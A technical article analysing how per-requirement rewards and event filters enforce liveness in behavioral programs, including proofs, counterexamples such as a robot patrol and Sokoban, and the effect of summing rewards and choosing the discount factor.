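# Summing per-requirement rewards for several liveness goals

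## Liveness requirements, rewards and what counts as correct

A liveness requirement says that something good must happen in a running system, either eventually or again and again. For example, a server must eventually answer every request, and a robot must keep returning to its charger. Such systems can be built with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. When there are several requirements, people often give each its own reward and add the rewards together. A program with a high total may still neglect one of the requirements, depending on the system, the rewards and what counts as success.

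The terms used here come from program verification and the theory of sequential decisions. Work on behavioral programming draws on both. In this style of software design, independent modules each specify what the system may, must and must not do. *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* (2024) adds liveness requirements to that style. The journal version, *Adding liveness to behavioral programming* (2025), offers two ways to execute the resulting programs. One uses automata, and the other uses Markov decision processes and scales up through deep reinforcement learning.

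### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport distinguished safety from liveness in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) proposed a formal definition of liveness. The paper treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (if the program stops, its last state repeats forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property rules out some bad thing. Mutual exclusion, for example, forbids two processes from being inside a critical section, a stretch of code meant for one process at a time, at the same moment. An execution that breaks this rule does so at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A liveness property requires some good thing to happen. Guaranteed service, for example, requires that every request is eventually served, which remains possible however long a request has waited.

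P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can extend to an execution in P. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some infinite continuation β such that αβ belongs to P. An observer therefore cannot tell from a running system's log alone, however long, that the system has broken a liveness requirement, and must also know something about the mechanism that produces the log.

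Adding a deadline to a liveness requirement makes it a safety property. "The server answers within ten seconds" is a safety property because ten seconds of silence are enough to show a violation. In *Liveness*, a session of his online tutorial, Lamport defends liveness against the complaint that it is useless because a program that terminates "eventually" might run for a billion years first. He replies that a program that never terminates will not terminate in a billion years either, so a failed liveness check is informative. He adds that understanding why a program meets a liveness property can help in judging whether it is fast enough.

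"Eventually" and "infinitely often" are different requirements. A single visit to the charger satisfies "the robot eventually visits the charger", even if the robot never returns. "The robot visits the charger infinitely often" requires another visit after every visit, but it sets no minimum frequency. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, give an example with two places, one of which the agent must visit infinitely often while the other gives a reward of 1 per step. An agent that stays k steps in the rewarding place before each required visit, and lets k grow without limit, meets the requirement and still gets a long-run average reward of 1, the same as if it had never left.

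A system with several requirements can also keep making progress overall while one requirement stays unmet forever, as one of Lamport's exercises shows. In the exercise, a semaphore (a simple lock) admits processes to a critical section one at a time. Under a weak assumption about scheduling, the algorithm passes the check that whenever some process is waiting, some process gets in, but fails the stricter check that every waiting process gets in. TLC, a program that searches for executions that break a property, finds one in which a process waits forever while others come and go.

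Requirements can also contradict each other. Alpern and Schneider give the example of "from some point on, only state a" and "from some point on, only state b". Each is a liveness property, but no execution satisfies both. "Infinitely often" requirements are easier to combine. They are absolute liveness properties, which means that a run that satisfies one still satisfies it when any finite beginning is added in front. Kazemi and colleagues show that requiring two absolute liveness properties together gives another absolute liveness property, unless no run can satisfy both. A particular system may still make it impossible to satisfy both, for instance if a one-way door separates two places that a robot has to keep visiting.

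### Decisions, rewards and the best policy

A Markov decision process is the usual model of an agent acting in an uncertain environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a) for each step, a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, and a rule for choosing the first state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

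The agent aims to maximise the expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. If the only reward is 1 on reaching a goal d steps away, the return is γ^d, so a shorter path gives a higher return. With γ = 0.9, a goal ten steps away gives about 0.35. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite, but it also concentrates the weight on the early part of a run. With γ = 0.99, everything after the first thousand steps carries about 0.004 per cent of the total weight. An "infinitely often" requirement, however, depends only on what happens after the first thousand steps, or after any other finite number of steps.

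A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general it may use the whole history so far and may randomise. A memoryless policy (the textbooks say "stationary") looks only at the current state, and a deterministic one never randomises. The action value Q*(s,a) is the best expected return available to an agent that starts in s, takes action a and then acts as well as possible. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

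Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally by taking an action with the highest value in each state.

A finite process with a single discounted reward therefore always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. Agarwal and colleagues prove that one such policy is optimal from every starting state, even when compared with policies that use the full history and randomise. The key step in the proof is that the best return obtainable from s′ onwards does not depend on the states, actions and rewards before s′, so remembering them cannot improve the return. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) states the same result.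 *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) gives a computer-checked version for finite processes, but it compares memoryless policies only with one another.

The theorem guarantees that such a policy exists but does not rule out others. When two actions tie for the highest value, the agent may take either or choose between them at random. The theorem also does not cover an agent with imperfect estimates. If every estimated action value is within ε of Q*, Belomestny and colleagues give an upper bound of 2ε/(1−γ) on what an agent can lose by relying on the estimates, which is 200ε when γ = 0.99.

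All of this assumes that the goal is a single discounted sum of rewards. Other goals can require memory. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) studies problems that trade off one "infinitely often" requirement against others, where memoryless policies are not enough, even with randomisation. Randomised memoryless policies are enough for problems with constraints on discounted rewards.

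### Acceptance sets

*Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* marks states with must-finish labels. The label L_i(s) is 1 if requirement i is still outstanding in state s, and 0 otherwise. A run is live if every requirement's label is 0 infinitely often. A label may return to 1 any number of times and stay there for any finite time.

The same condition has an older form in automata theory. Each requirement i has an acceptance set F_i = {s : L_i(s) = 0}, which contains the states where its label is 0. The Büchi condition, named after the logician Julius Richard Büchi, requires a run to visit a single acceptance set infinitely often. The generalised Büchi condition requires the run to visit each of several acceptance sets infinitely often. In a finite system, this means that inf(ρ), the set of states that occur infinitely often in a run ρ, shares at least one state with each of F₁, …, F_n. Some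 definitions use acceptance sets of transitions instead of states, but the idea is the same.

Many requirements are more complicated than "keep visiting this set". Two standard tools for writing them down are linear temporal logic and Büchi automata, and *PlatoLTL* (2026) uses both to train agents on many tasks. Linear temporal logic builds formulas about infinite runs from statements about single states and operators such as F (eventually) and G (always), so GF a means "a holds infinitely often". A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that follows a run step by step and accepts it if the machine passes through accepting states infinitely often. Running the automaton alongside the decision process gives a larger process whose states also record progress towards the requirement. Kazemi and colleagues note that a memoryless policy is enough on the larger process, but that the same behaviour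 may need finite memory on the original one.

### The two-room patrol

The discussion from here on uses a small invented example. A robot patrols two rooms, A and B, joined by a corridor, C. In a room it may wait or step into the corridor, and from the corridor it steps into either room. Every move succeeds. The first requirement is that the robot visits A infinitely often, and the second is that it visits B infinitely often. The labels follow a pattern from *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive*, where each of several boxes has its own label.

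| State | Possible moves | Label for A | Label for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wait in A, go to C | 0 | 1 |
| B | wait in B, go to C | 1 | 0 |
| C | go to A, go to B | 1 | 1 |

The labels are (0,1) in A, (1,0) in B and (1,1) in C. The acceptance sets are {A} and {B}. A run that repeats A, C, B, C forever is live, and so is one in which the robot waits a year in each room before moving on. A run that visits B a hundred times and then stays in A forever is not live. In the corridor, C, both labels are 1 whichever room the robot has just left, because the state does not include that information.

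### Three meanings of "correct"

Calling a method correct for such a task may mean that it is sound, so every run it produces is live, that it is complete, so it never rules out a live run, or that it satisfies all the requirements with the highest probability any policy could achieve.

A controller that makes the patrol robot alternate between the rooms without ever waiting is sound but not complete, because it excludes every live run that includes a wait. A controller that permits every move and leaves the choice to another part of the program is complete, but if that part always selects "wait", the robot never leaves its first room and the probability of a live run is zero. Completeness matters in behavioral programming because other modules may be written to favor one event over another, and a controller that forbids more than it must prevents some of those choices.

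For randomised methods, soundness usually means that the runs are live with probability one ("almost surely"). For example, a robot that chooses every move by coin toss could in principle draw "wait" for ever, but with probability one it visits both rooms infinitely often. The first theorem in *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* has two parts, completeness and almost-sure soundness.

In some systems no method is sound even in this weaker sense. Suppose the robot must first cross one of two old bridges to reach the rooms, and a fall ends the patrol. One bridge holds with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. The best policy takes the stronger bridge and then patrols properly, which gives a live run with probability 0.9. This policy is correct only in the third sense, because one run in ten fails and the policy rules out the live runs that cross the weaker bridge. A sound method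 that keeps the system running is always correct in the third sense too, because it succeeds with probability one and no policy can do better.

Work on reinforcement learning from temporal logic mostly aims at the third sense. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) define the task as finding a policy, with finite memory if needed, that maximizes the probability of satisfying the specification over all policies, from every state and without knowing the transition probabilities in advance. When the specification has several requirements, this is the probability of meeting all of them in the same run, which can be much lower than the probability of meeting any one of them. For example, if the patrol robot starts in the corridor, picks a room by a single coin toss and waits there forever, it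 meets each of its two requirements with probability one half, but both with probability zero.

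## Turning one requirement into a reward, and what is proved about it

### Modules that request, wait for and block events

In behavioral programming, a program consists of small scripts, or modules, usually one for each requirement. Before every step, each module states which events it requests, which it waits for without requesting, and which it blocks. A central arbiter picks an event that some module requests and no module blocks, then resumes the modules that requested it or waited for it. *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that mixes water from two taps. One module requests HOT three times and another requests COLD three times, so the six events can come in any of twenty orders. If the programmer later decides that HOT must never occur twice in a row, a third module can enforce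 this, without changes to the first two, by waiting for HOT and then blocking it until another event has happened.

Only four of the twenty orders satisfy the new rule, and nothing makes the program choose one of them. If the arbiter picks COLD three times and then HOT, the third module blocks HOT, no module requests anything else, and the program stops with two portions of hot water missing. Blocking is enough for safety requirements, because a module can block an event whenever it is forbidden, but a module cannot use blocking to express that an event must still happen.

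*Extending Behavioral Programming Towards Improved Software Engineering Practices* (Yaacov, 2021) describes an endless version of the program, with events A and B in place of HOT and COLD and an idle event I that one module requests forever after its third B. In the run BBBAIII… the program never blocks or breaks anything it should not, but A happens only once instead of three times. The programmer could prevent such runs by dictating the exact order of events, but that would also exclude acceptable runs and is hard to do correctly in a large program.

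Yaacov's alternative is the must-finish idiom, which lets a module mark the points in its script where it must not stay for ever. The must-finish label L(s) is 1 at these points and 0 elsewhere. Tom Yaacov, Achiya Elyasaf and Gera Weiss developed the idiom further in *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive*, and *Adding liveness to behavioral programming* adds a user study. The arbiter still needs a way to choose events so that the run is live, and the reward serves this purpose.

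### The reward and the event filter

A step from state s to state s′ earns a reward of L(s) − L(s′), where L(s) is the label of s. The reward is −1 when the label changes from 0 to 1, +1 when it changes from 1 to 0, and 0 when it stays the same. For example, if the labels along a run are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, the rewards are −1, 0, 0, +1, 0, −1.

Once a learning algorithm has estimated the action values Q* for this reward, the program could always choose the event with the highest value. In the two-room patrol, with the single requirement of visiting room A infinitely often, a robot that did this would walk to A and stay there. Its run would be live, but the robot would never wait in B or go back to it, although many live runs include both. Yaacov therefore uses the values only to rule events out. At time t, the event filter permits event e in state s_t if

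R₀ + R₁ + … + R_{t−1} + Q*(s_t, e) > −1

where R₀, …, R_{t−1} are the rewards so far. The filter counts past rewards in full and discounts future ones. A sampler then picks at random among the permitted events, giving each the same probability.

In Theorem 1 of *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive*, completeness means that every live run passes this filter at every step, and almost-sure soundness means that runs the sampler draws from the permitted events are live with probability one. Yaacov's thesis proves an earlier version with a separate value function and filter for each module.

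### The proof

The proof assumes that the label starts at 0. The undiscounted sum of past rewards is then 0 whenever the current label is 0, and −1 whenever it is 1. Yaacov proves this by induction, since the sum drops by one when the label changes from 0 to 1 and rises by one when it changes back. The filter therefore tests whether an event's value is above −1 while the requirement is settled (label 0), and above 0 while it is outstanding (label 1).

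The non-zero rewards alternate, beginning with −1. Two rewards of −1 with only zeros between them would require the label to rise twice without falling in between, which is impossible. A similar argument rules out two rewards of +1 with only zeros between them.

The third claim concerns the discounted return of a live run, measured from any time t. If the label is 1 at time t, the next non-zero reward is +1 because the run is live. Any later −1 comes after a +1 with a larger discounted weight, so the return is above 0. If the label is 0 at time t, the next non-zero reward, if there is one, is −1. This lowers the return by at most 1, and a later +1 partly offsets it, so the return stays above −1.

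Completeness follows because Q*(s_t, e_t), the best return available after event e_t, is at least as high as the return that the live run earns. That return is greater than 0 when the label is 1 and greater than −1 when the label is 0, as the filter requires.

Soundness requires a fourth claim, that if Q*(s_t, e_t) is above 0 and the label is not already 0, some path starting with e_t leads to a state with label 0. If no such path existed, the label would stay at 1 along the optimal path, so every reward and the value would be 0. This argument assumes that an event in a given state always leads to the same next state, as in Yaacov's definition of a behavioral program.

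Suppose the sampler produces a run that is not live. From some time on, the label is always 1, so every event the sampler picks has a value above 0. At each of these steps, the filter permits every event along some path to a state with label 0. The sampler could take such a path at any time, and Yaacov concludes that the probability of never doing so is zero.

The last step is valid if the program has finitely many states. Suppose it has N states and at most b events to choose from in each. The shortest path to label 0 then has at most N steps, so the sampler follows it with probability at least b^(−N). The probability that the sampler does not reach label 0 in j successive blocks of N steps is at most (1 − b^(−N))^j, which tends to 0 as j grows.

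The conclusion can be false when there are infinitely many states. One example is a lift in a building with no top floor, where the label is 0 on the ground floor and 1 on all others. From the ground floor the lift can only go up. On every other floor, two different events move it up one floor and a third moves it down one. The ground floor is always reachable, so the filter permits all three events, and the sampler moves the lift up two times out of three. If x is the probability that the lift ever returns from the first floor to the ground floor, then x = 1/3 + (2/3)x², and the relevant solution is x = 1/2. Each time the lift leaves the ground floor, it therefore has a probability of 1/2 of never returning, so with probability one it eventually stops coming back. The run is then not live, even though every step passes the filter. Infinite state spaces occur in practice, since one of Yaacov's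 two test programs tracks the positions of cars as real numbers.

### What the filter tests

A simple identity explains why the proof works. The discounted return from s₀ is the sum of γ^t (L(s_t) − L(s_{t+1})) over all t. Each label after the first appears twice in this sum, once when the run enters the state and once when it leaves. Collecting the two terms gives

return = L(s₀) + Σ_{t≥1} (γ^t − γ^{t−1}) L(s_t) = L(s₀) − (1−γ) Σ_{t≥1} γ^{t−1} L(s_t)

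The weights (1−γ), (1−γ)γ, (1−γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the last term is a weighted average of the future labels. This is the discounted unmet average m for a single requirement, and the identity becomes

return = L(s₀) − m

Maximising the return therefore means minimising m. If m*(s,e) is the lowest average the program can achieve after event e in state s, then Q*(s,e) = L(s) − m*(s,e). Past rewards add up to −L(s_t) when the run starts with label 0. The L(s_t) terms cancel, so the filter's condition reduces to m*(s_t, e) < 1.

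An average of zeros and ones with positive weights equals 1 only if every entry is 1. The filter therefore permits an event exactly when a state with label 0 is still reachable after it. This holds for every discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1, so the choice of γ doesn't matter if the values are exact.

In the two-room patrol, room A is reachable from everywhere, so the filter permits every move. With γ = 0.9, a robot in room B gets a value of 0.9 for leaving at once and 0.81 for waiting once more and then walking to A. Both values are above 0, so the filter would let the robot wait in B forever. Only the sampler's random choices bring it back to A, after six steps on average.

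By the same identity, if the label starts at 1, past rewards add up to 1 − L(s_t), and the filter's condition becomes 1 − m* > −1. This is always true, so the filter permits every event, including those after which the label can never be 0 again. Yaacov considers the assumption about the starting label reasonable and not restrictive, but the thesis's own example of must-finish doesn't satisfy it. The module that must perform A three times is marked must-finish from its first request, so its label starts at 1.

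In that program, a second B before any A makes a third A impossible, because only one B remains to separate the A events. When the label starts at 1, the past rewards at that point add up to 0 and the value of the second B is also 0, so the filter permits it. The programmer can fix this by adding an unmarked start state, or by replacing the sum of past rewards with −L(s_t), so that an event passes if Q*(s,e) > L(s) − 1. The second B then scores −1 + 0 = −1 and fails the test.

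### A program that gets stuck

A live run must reach label 0 infinitely often, but the filter only checks whether the program can reach it once more. An invented program with four states shows the difference. In state s₀, which has label 0, the program can choose event e or e′. Event e leads to s₁, which also has label 0, but the only event in s₁ leads to a must-finish state that the program can never leave. Event e′ leads to a state with label 0 where the program can stay forever.

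| State | Event | What follows | Q* | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | e | s₁, then label 1 for ever | −γ | permits it |
| s₀ | e′ | label 0 for ever | 0 | permits it |
| s₁ | the only event | label 1 for ever | −1 | forbids it |

After e, the program receives a reward of 0 on the first step and −1 on the second, so the value of e is −γ. The filter permits e because this value is above −1. In s₁, which the program reaches with probability one half, the only available event has a value of exactly −1, so the filter blocks it and the sampler has no event to choose.

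Theorem 1 remains true in this example. The only live run uses e′ and passes the filter, and no infinite run through e passes it. But the theorem covers only infinite runs that pass the filter, while a program has to choose events one at a time and may reach a point where it cannot continue. Yaacov's proof assumes that the sampler always produces a complete passing run. The thesis also states, when discussing its test programs, that the theory assumes infinite runs. According to *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive*, the sampler gets stuck only when no run can satisfy the specification. The four-state program is a counterexample, because choosing e′ would have satisfied the specification. The abstract of *Adding liveness to behavioral programming* lists a formal analysis of the mechanism but mentions no condition that would exclude such dead ends.

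If the example is changed so that e′ leads back to s₀ after a few steps, the sampler has the same choice in every round. Its chance of still running after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024, and it eventually gets stuck with probability one.

If the sampler entered a state through a permitted event, it can get stuck there only if the state's label is 0. If the label were 1, the filter would have permitted that event only because a later state with label 0 was reachable, so the next event on the way to that state would also be permitted. The requirement is therefore always settled when the program stops.

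Whether this counts as a failure depends on how one treats a stopped program. Yaacov and colleagues use a translation to check behavioral programs automatically, and it treats a program with no selectable event as terminated. Alpern and Schneider's convention treats a stopped program as repeating its last state forever, so the run ending in s₁ would count as live. But in practice, stopping also halts every other module, including any that still have something outstanding.

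### A stricter threshold

For a finite program in which every event has a fixed outcome, a discount factor close to 1 and a threshold slightly above −1 can repair the filter without changing the reward. The calculation below goes beyond the published theorem.

Call a state viable if some live run starts from it, and let N be the number of states. Suppose first that an event leads to a state that is not viable. No run from there can visit the same label-0 state twice, because the program could then repeat the same circuit for ever and the run would be live. Such a run therefore has at most N − 1 visits to label 0, each of which lowers m by at most 1 − γ. It follows that

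m* ≥ 1 − (N−1)(1−γ)

Now suppose that the event leads to a viable state. Some run from there reaches label 0 within N steps, and again at least once in every N steps after that. Adding up the weights of these visits gives

m* ≤ 1 − γ^(N−1)/N

If 1 − γ is at most 1/N², every event that leads to a viable state has a lower m* than every event that does not. A threshold of −1 + (N−1)(1−γ) separates the two kinds, so the filter permits exactly the events that lead to viable states. Every viable state has at least one event leading to another viable state, so a sampler that starts in a viable state never gets stuck. All live runs pass the filter, because they never leave the viable states. The earlier argument for finite programs shows that the sampler's runs are live with probability one.

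In the four-state program, γ = 0.95 is high enough, and the new threshold is −0.85. Event e has a value of −0.95 and fails, while e′ has a value of 0 and passes.

The discount factor matters because a short period with label 0 now can outweigh regular visits later. Suppose that e′ instead leads to a loop in which the label is 1 for nine steps and 0 on the tenth. With γ = 0.9, m is 0.90 for the doomed event e and about 0.94 for the loop. No threshold can permit the loop while forbidding e, and a program that maximised the return would choose e. With γ = 0.99, m is 0.99 for e and about 0.90 for the loop, so the loop correctly ranks as better.

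In the worst case, the repair requires a very high discount factor. A program with 1,000 states can need γ to be at least 0.999999, at which a reward a million steps away still counts for more than a third of its undiscounted value. Values discounted this slowly are difficult to learn from experience.

Errors in the learned values are also a problem for the original filter. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a robot with an outstanding requirement needs 500 steps to reach a place where the label is 0, and can then stay there. The correct event has a value of about 0.0066 and an event that leads nowhere has a value of 0, so an error of 0.01 is enough for the filter to confuse them. Yaacov attributes the imperfect results on the larger test programs to such errors.

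Random outcomes create a different problem, which neither threshold solves. Yaacov and colleagues added a construct that lets a module make random choices with given probabilities, so the same event can lead to different next states. In such a program m* is an expected value, and it is below 1 whenever there is any chance of reaching label 0. The filter permits both of the old bridges in the earlier example, since either might hold, even if the threshold is raised slightly above −1. The sampler chooses between them at random and produces a live run with probability 0.7, compared with 0.9 for the best policy.

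## What the sum of the rewards measures

When a program has several liveness requirements, Yaacov's thesis uses a separate filter for each, and an event must pass them all. *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* simplifies this by adding the rewards of all the requirements at each step and learning a single set of action values for the total. For example, a step that settles two requirements and makes a third outstanding earns 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The paper acknowledges that it has no formal proof that this method is correct.

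With ten requirements, summing the rewards lets the learner train once instead of ten times, with no extra module to coordinate separately trained ones. The learner also uses the program's existing states, whereas many other methods add a counter to record which requirement is due next, which can multiply the number of states by ten.

The sum is also easy to program. In bppy, the Python library for behavioral programs that grew out of Yaacov's thesis work, a module can attach a numerical reward to each point where it pauses for the next event. By default, the total reward is the sum of these rewards over all active modules, according to the library's guide *Learning a BProgram as a gym environment*. Programmers who want to combine the rewards differently have to write their own function.

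### The sum counts unmet requirements

The unmet count k(s) is the number of requirements whose must-finish label is 1 in state s. Each requirement earns L_i(s) − L_i(s′) on a step from s to s′, so together they earn k(s) − k(s′), the drop in the unmet count. The identity for one requirement applies to each of them, and adding the n identities gives

return = k(s₀) − m, where m = (1−γ) Σ_{t≥1} γ^{t−1} k(s_t)

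Here m is the discounted average of the unmet count. Suppose the unmet count along a run is 0, 2, 1 and then 0 forever. The rewards are −2, +1, +1 and then 0, so with γ = 0.9 the return is −2 + 0.9 + 0.81 = −0.29. The average is m = 0.1 × (2 + 0.9) = 0.29, which agrees with the identity.

Since the starting count k(s₀) is fixed, a policy that maximises the return minimises m. An agent trained on the sum therefore learns to keep the average number of unmet requirements low, with more weight on the near future. The same holds for expected values when events have random outcomes.

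A run is live, however, only if no requirement stays unmet for ever. Suppose a program has five requirements and can run in two ways. In the first run, four requirements are always met and the fifth never is, so m = 1. In the second, the program meets each requirement at one step in every ten, so each is unmet nine tenths of the time and m is about 4.5 for γ close to 1. Only the second run is live, but the first gets a much higher summed reward.

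m also doesn't show which requirements are unmet. It equals 1, and the total reward is the same, whether a single requirement is never met or two requirements alternate so that exactly one is unmet at every step.

If a program earns nothing after it stops, its return is the same as if the last state repeated forever. The training environment in bppy ends a run this way when no event is available. It also ends the run, with a reward of 0, when the learner picks an unavailable event, such as one that a module blocks.

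This second rule can distort the learned values. In the four-state program discussed earlier, the only event in s₁ has a value of −1, but a learner that picks an unavailable event there gets 0. If the learner includes unavailable events when it looks for the best next event, it assigns event e, which leads to s₁, a value of 0 instead of the correct −γ. Event e then has the same value as the safe event e′. To avoid this, the learner has to leave unavailable events out of the maximum in the Bellman equation.

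### Choosing a threshold

The event filter for one requirement compares past rewards plus the action value with −1. With a sum of n rewards, it is not obvious that −1 is still the right number. Let the threshold be −c, so that the filter permits event e in state s_t if

R₀ + R₁ + … + R_{t−1} + Q*(s_t, e) > −c

If all labels start at 0, past rewards add up to −k(s_t). By the identity, Q*(s_t, e) = k(s_t) − m*(s_t, e), where m* is the lowest discounted unmet average that the program can achieve after e. The two k(s_t) terms cancel, and the condition becomes m*(s_t, e) < c. If some labels start at 1, the condition loosens to m*(s_t, e) < c + k(s₀). Adding a start state with every label at 0 fixes this, as it does for one requirement.

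Take c = 1 first, in a program with finitely many states whose events have fixed outcomes. The unmet count is a whole number, so its average can be below 1 only if it is 0 at some point. After any permitted event, the program can therefore reach a state where every requirement is settled at once. The filter also permits the remaining events on the best route to that state. To see why, let s′ be the state after a permitted event e, and let e′ be the best event in s′. Then

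m*(s, e) = (1−γ) k(s′) + γ m*(s′, e′)

If the left side is below 1 and k(s′) is at least 1, then m*(s′, e′) is also below 1. The sampler therefore always has at least some minimum probability of following the route to the end, so the argument for one requirement applies here too. With probability one, an infinite run that passes the filter reaches a count of 0 infinitely often.

Such a run is live, and it also meets a stricter condition, that all modules are free of their must-finish labels at the same moment infinitely often. Yaacov distinguishes this from the weaker condition that each module is free of its own label infinitely often, though not necessarily when the others are. The thesis covers the weaker condition and leaves the stricter one to future work. A filter on the sum with c = 1 enforces the stricter one.

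This strictness can make the filter block live runs. In the two-room patrol, the robot can't be in both rooms at once, so at least one label is always 1 and m* is never below 1. Even with an extra start state where both labels are 0, the filter with c = 1 forbids every move.

Setting c = n, the number of requirements, removes this problem. On a live run, every label is 0 at some future time, so each requirement's average is below 1 and the sum of the n averages is below n. The filter therefore never blocks a live run. But the sum is also the average, over time, of the number of unmet requirements, and this average falls below n if even one requirement is met at one step. The filter therefore permits an event whenever the program can later reach a state where at least one requirement is met. A run that keeps meeting the same requirement and never meets the others passes at every step.

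No fixed value of c avoids both problems when there are two or more requirements. If c is above 1, the filter permits an event after which one requirement is never met and the others always are, because m* is then exactly 1. If c is 1 or less, the filter blocks the whole patrol.

*Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* defines its filter with a threshold of −1 and applies it to the sum without naming another threshold or a discount factor. Read literally, this means c = 1. With that value, the filter can block live runs, but every infinite run it allows is live.

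### Separate filters can fail where the sum succeeds

Separate filters may not be the safer choice, because one requirement's filter may block another requirement's path to label 0. Yaacov's thesis claims that a run that passes every requirement's filter is live with probability one. However, the proof reuses the argument for a single requirement, which checks the path to label 0 only against that requirement's own filter.

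A hypothetical example shows that this gap matters. A robot starts at the entrance of a building, where both labels are 0, and can go into a workshop or a hall. In the workshop, both labels stay 0 forever. In the hall, both are 1, and the robot can wait there or go through one of two one-way doors. Behind the left door, only the first requirement is met from then on, and behind the right door, only the second is.

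With separate filters, the robot may enter the hall because it can still meet either requirement from there. Once it is inside, the second requirement's filter blocks the left door and the first requirement's filter blocks the right door. Both filters allow waiting, since it keeps both doors available, so the robot waits in the hall forever and meets neither requirement. At the entrance, the sampler picks the hall with probability one half, so half of all runs get stuck there even though the workshop was available.

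With the sum and c = 1, the robot never enters the hall. Its best option there would be to leave at once through a door, which gives m* = 2(1−γ) + γ = 2 − γ. This is above 1, so the filter blocks the hall, while the workshop has an average of 0 and passes. The value of the sum describes a single run that has to serve all the requirements, whereas the separate values may come from different runs, each the best for one requirement. With c = 2, the filter permits the hall and both doors, and the robot eventually goes through one of them and starves a requirement.

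| Filter | Building | Patrol, with an extra start state |
|---|---|---|
| One per requirement | half the runs stay in the hall for ever | live with probability one |
| Sum, c = 1 | always live | forbids every move |
| Sum, c = 2 | half the runs end behind a one-way door | live with probability one |

In the patrol, the two permissive filters allow every move, and the sampler's random choices take the robot to both rooms.

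### When maximising the sum is enough

Suppose a program has finitely many states and fixed outcomes, and can at some point settle all its requirements and keep them settled. Then, if γ is close enough to 1, every policy that maximises the summed reward produces a live run. The proof below uses only the identity and some counting, and does not appear in the behavioral-programming papers.

A state is winnable if some run from it reaches a point after which all labels stay 0. Suppose the start state is winnable. Let N be the number of states, and let M(s) be the lowest discounted unmet average over s and the states that follow it. An event that leads to s has m* = M(s).

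From a winnable state, the shortest route to a permanently settled state passes through at most N − 1 other states. In each of them, at most n requirements are unmet, so

M(s) ≤ n(1 − γ^(N−1))

From a state that is not winnable, the program can't pass through N states in a row with a count of 0. It would have to visit one of them twice, and could then repeat that circuit for ever with every requirement settled. At least one state in every N therefore has a count of 1 or more. Adding up the smallest possible weights of these states gives

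M(s) ≥ γ^(N−1)/N

If 1 − γ is at most 1/(nN²), every winnable state has a lower M than every state that is not winnable. In that case, an agent that starts in a winnable state and maximises the sum always moves to another winnable state.

It remains to show that the agent doesn't put off any requirement forever. If it did, the unmet count would be at least 1 from some time on, and so would its average from then on. But the rest of an optimal run is also optimal, and the agent is still in a winnable state, where the lowest possible average is below 1. This is a contradiction, so the run is live. The argument only assumes that the agent always picks an event with the highest value, so it also holds if the agent breaks ties at random.

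One-off tasks often meet the condition. If a robot has to deliver three parcels and each label stays at 0 after delivery, the condition holds as long as the program can deliver all three. Recurring tasks meet it if the program can stay in a state that satisfies all of them, but not if serving one task makes another outstanding again, as in the patrol.

### Sokoban

Sokoban, a test puzzle in both the thesis and *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive*, fits the condition well. The player pushes boxes around a walled board onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Yaacov's program, each box has its own module, whose label is 1 while the box is off target. When all the boxes are on targets, every label is 0.

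The labels can also stay at 0. After the final push, the player stands on the square the box has just left, and the square behind is empty. The player can step back and forth between the two forever without touching a box. Every solvable board is therefore winnable in the sense of the proof. A board with more boxes than targets is not winnable, because some box is always off target.

The worst-case bound on γ is far stricter than Sokoban needs. A board with 20 free squares and two boxes has 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 positions if the boxes are distinct, and the bound 1/(nN²) would require γ to be about 0.99999999. In Sokoban, the player can always keep a solved board solved, so an unsolvable position never reaches a count of 0, and its average is at least 1. If the player can solve every solvable position in at most d moves, the average from such a position is at most n(1 − γ^d), and γ is high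 enough if this number is below 1. For two boxes and d = 30, γ = 0.98 meets this condition.

At such a value of γ, the filter with c = 1 permits exactly the moves that leave the board solvable. A solvable board always has at least one such move, so the sampler never gets stuck.

### How the discount factor changes the result

Unlike the filter for one requirement, a filter on the sum with c = 1 depends on γ, so the choice of γ can determine whether the program may start a task. Suppose that after some event, the best the program can do is leave three requirements unmet in each of the next ten states and meet all three from then on. The run is live, and its average is m = 3(1 − γ^10).

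| γ | m | Filter with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.95 | blocks the event |
| 0.95 | 1.20 | blocks the event |
| 0.96 | 1.01 | blocks the event |
| 0.97 | 0.79 | permits it |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | permits it |

The switch occurs at γ ≈ 0.960, where γ^10 = 2/3. At lower discount factors, the ten waiting states are weighted so heavily that the filter treats the event as if it led to a permanent failure.

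In general, if n requirements are unmet for d states and then met for good, the filter permits the event when γ is above (1 − 1/n)^(1/d). This threshold is 0 for a single requirement, so γ doesn't matter in that case. For three requirements, the threshold rises from 0.960 to 0.996 if the delay grows from ten states to a hundred. For ten requirements and a delay of ten states, it is 0.990. A programmer who adds requirements to a working program may therefore have to raise γ, even if the new requirements are easy to meet.

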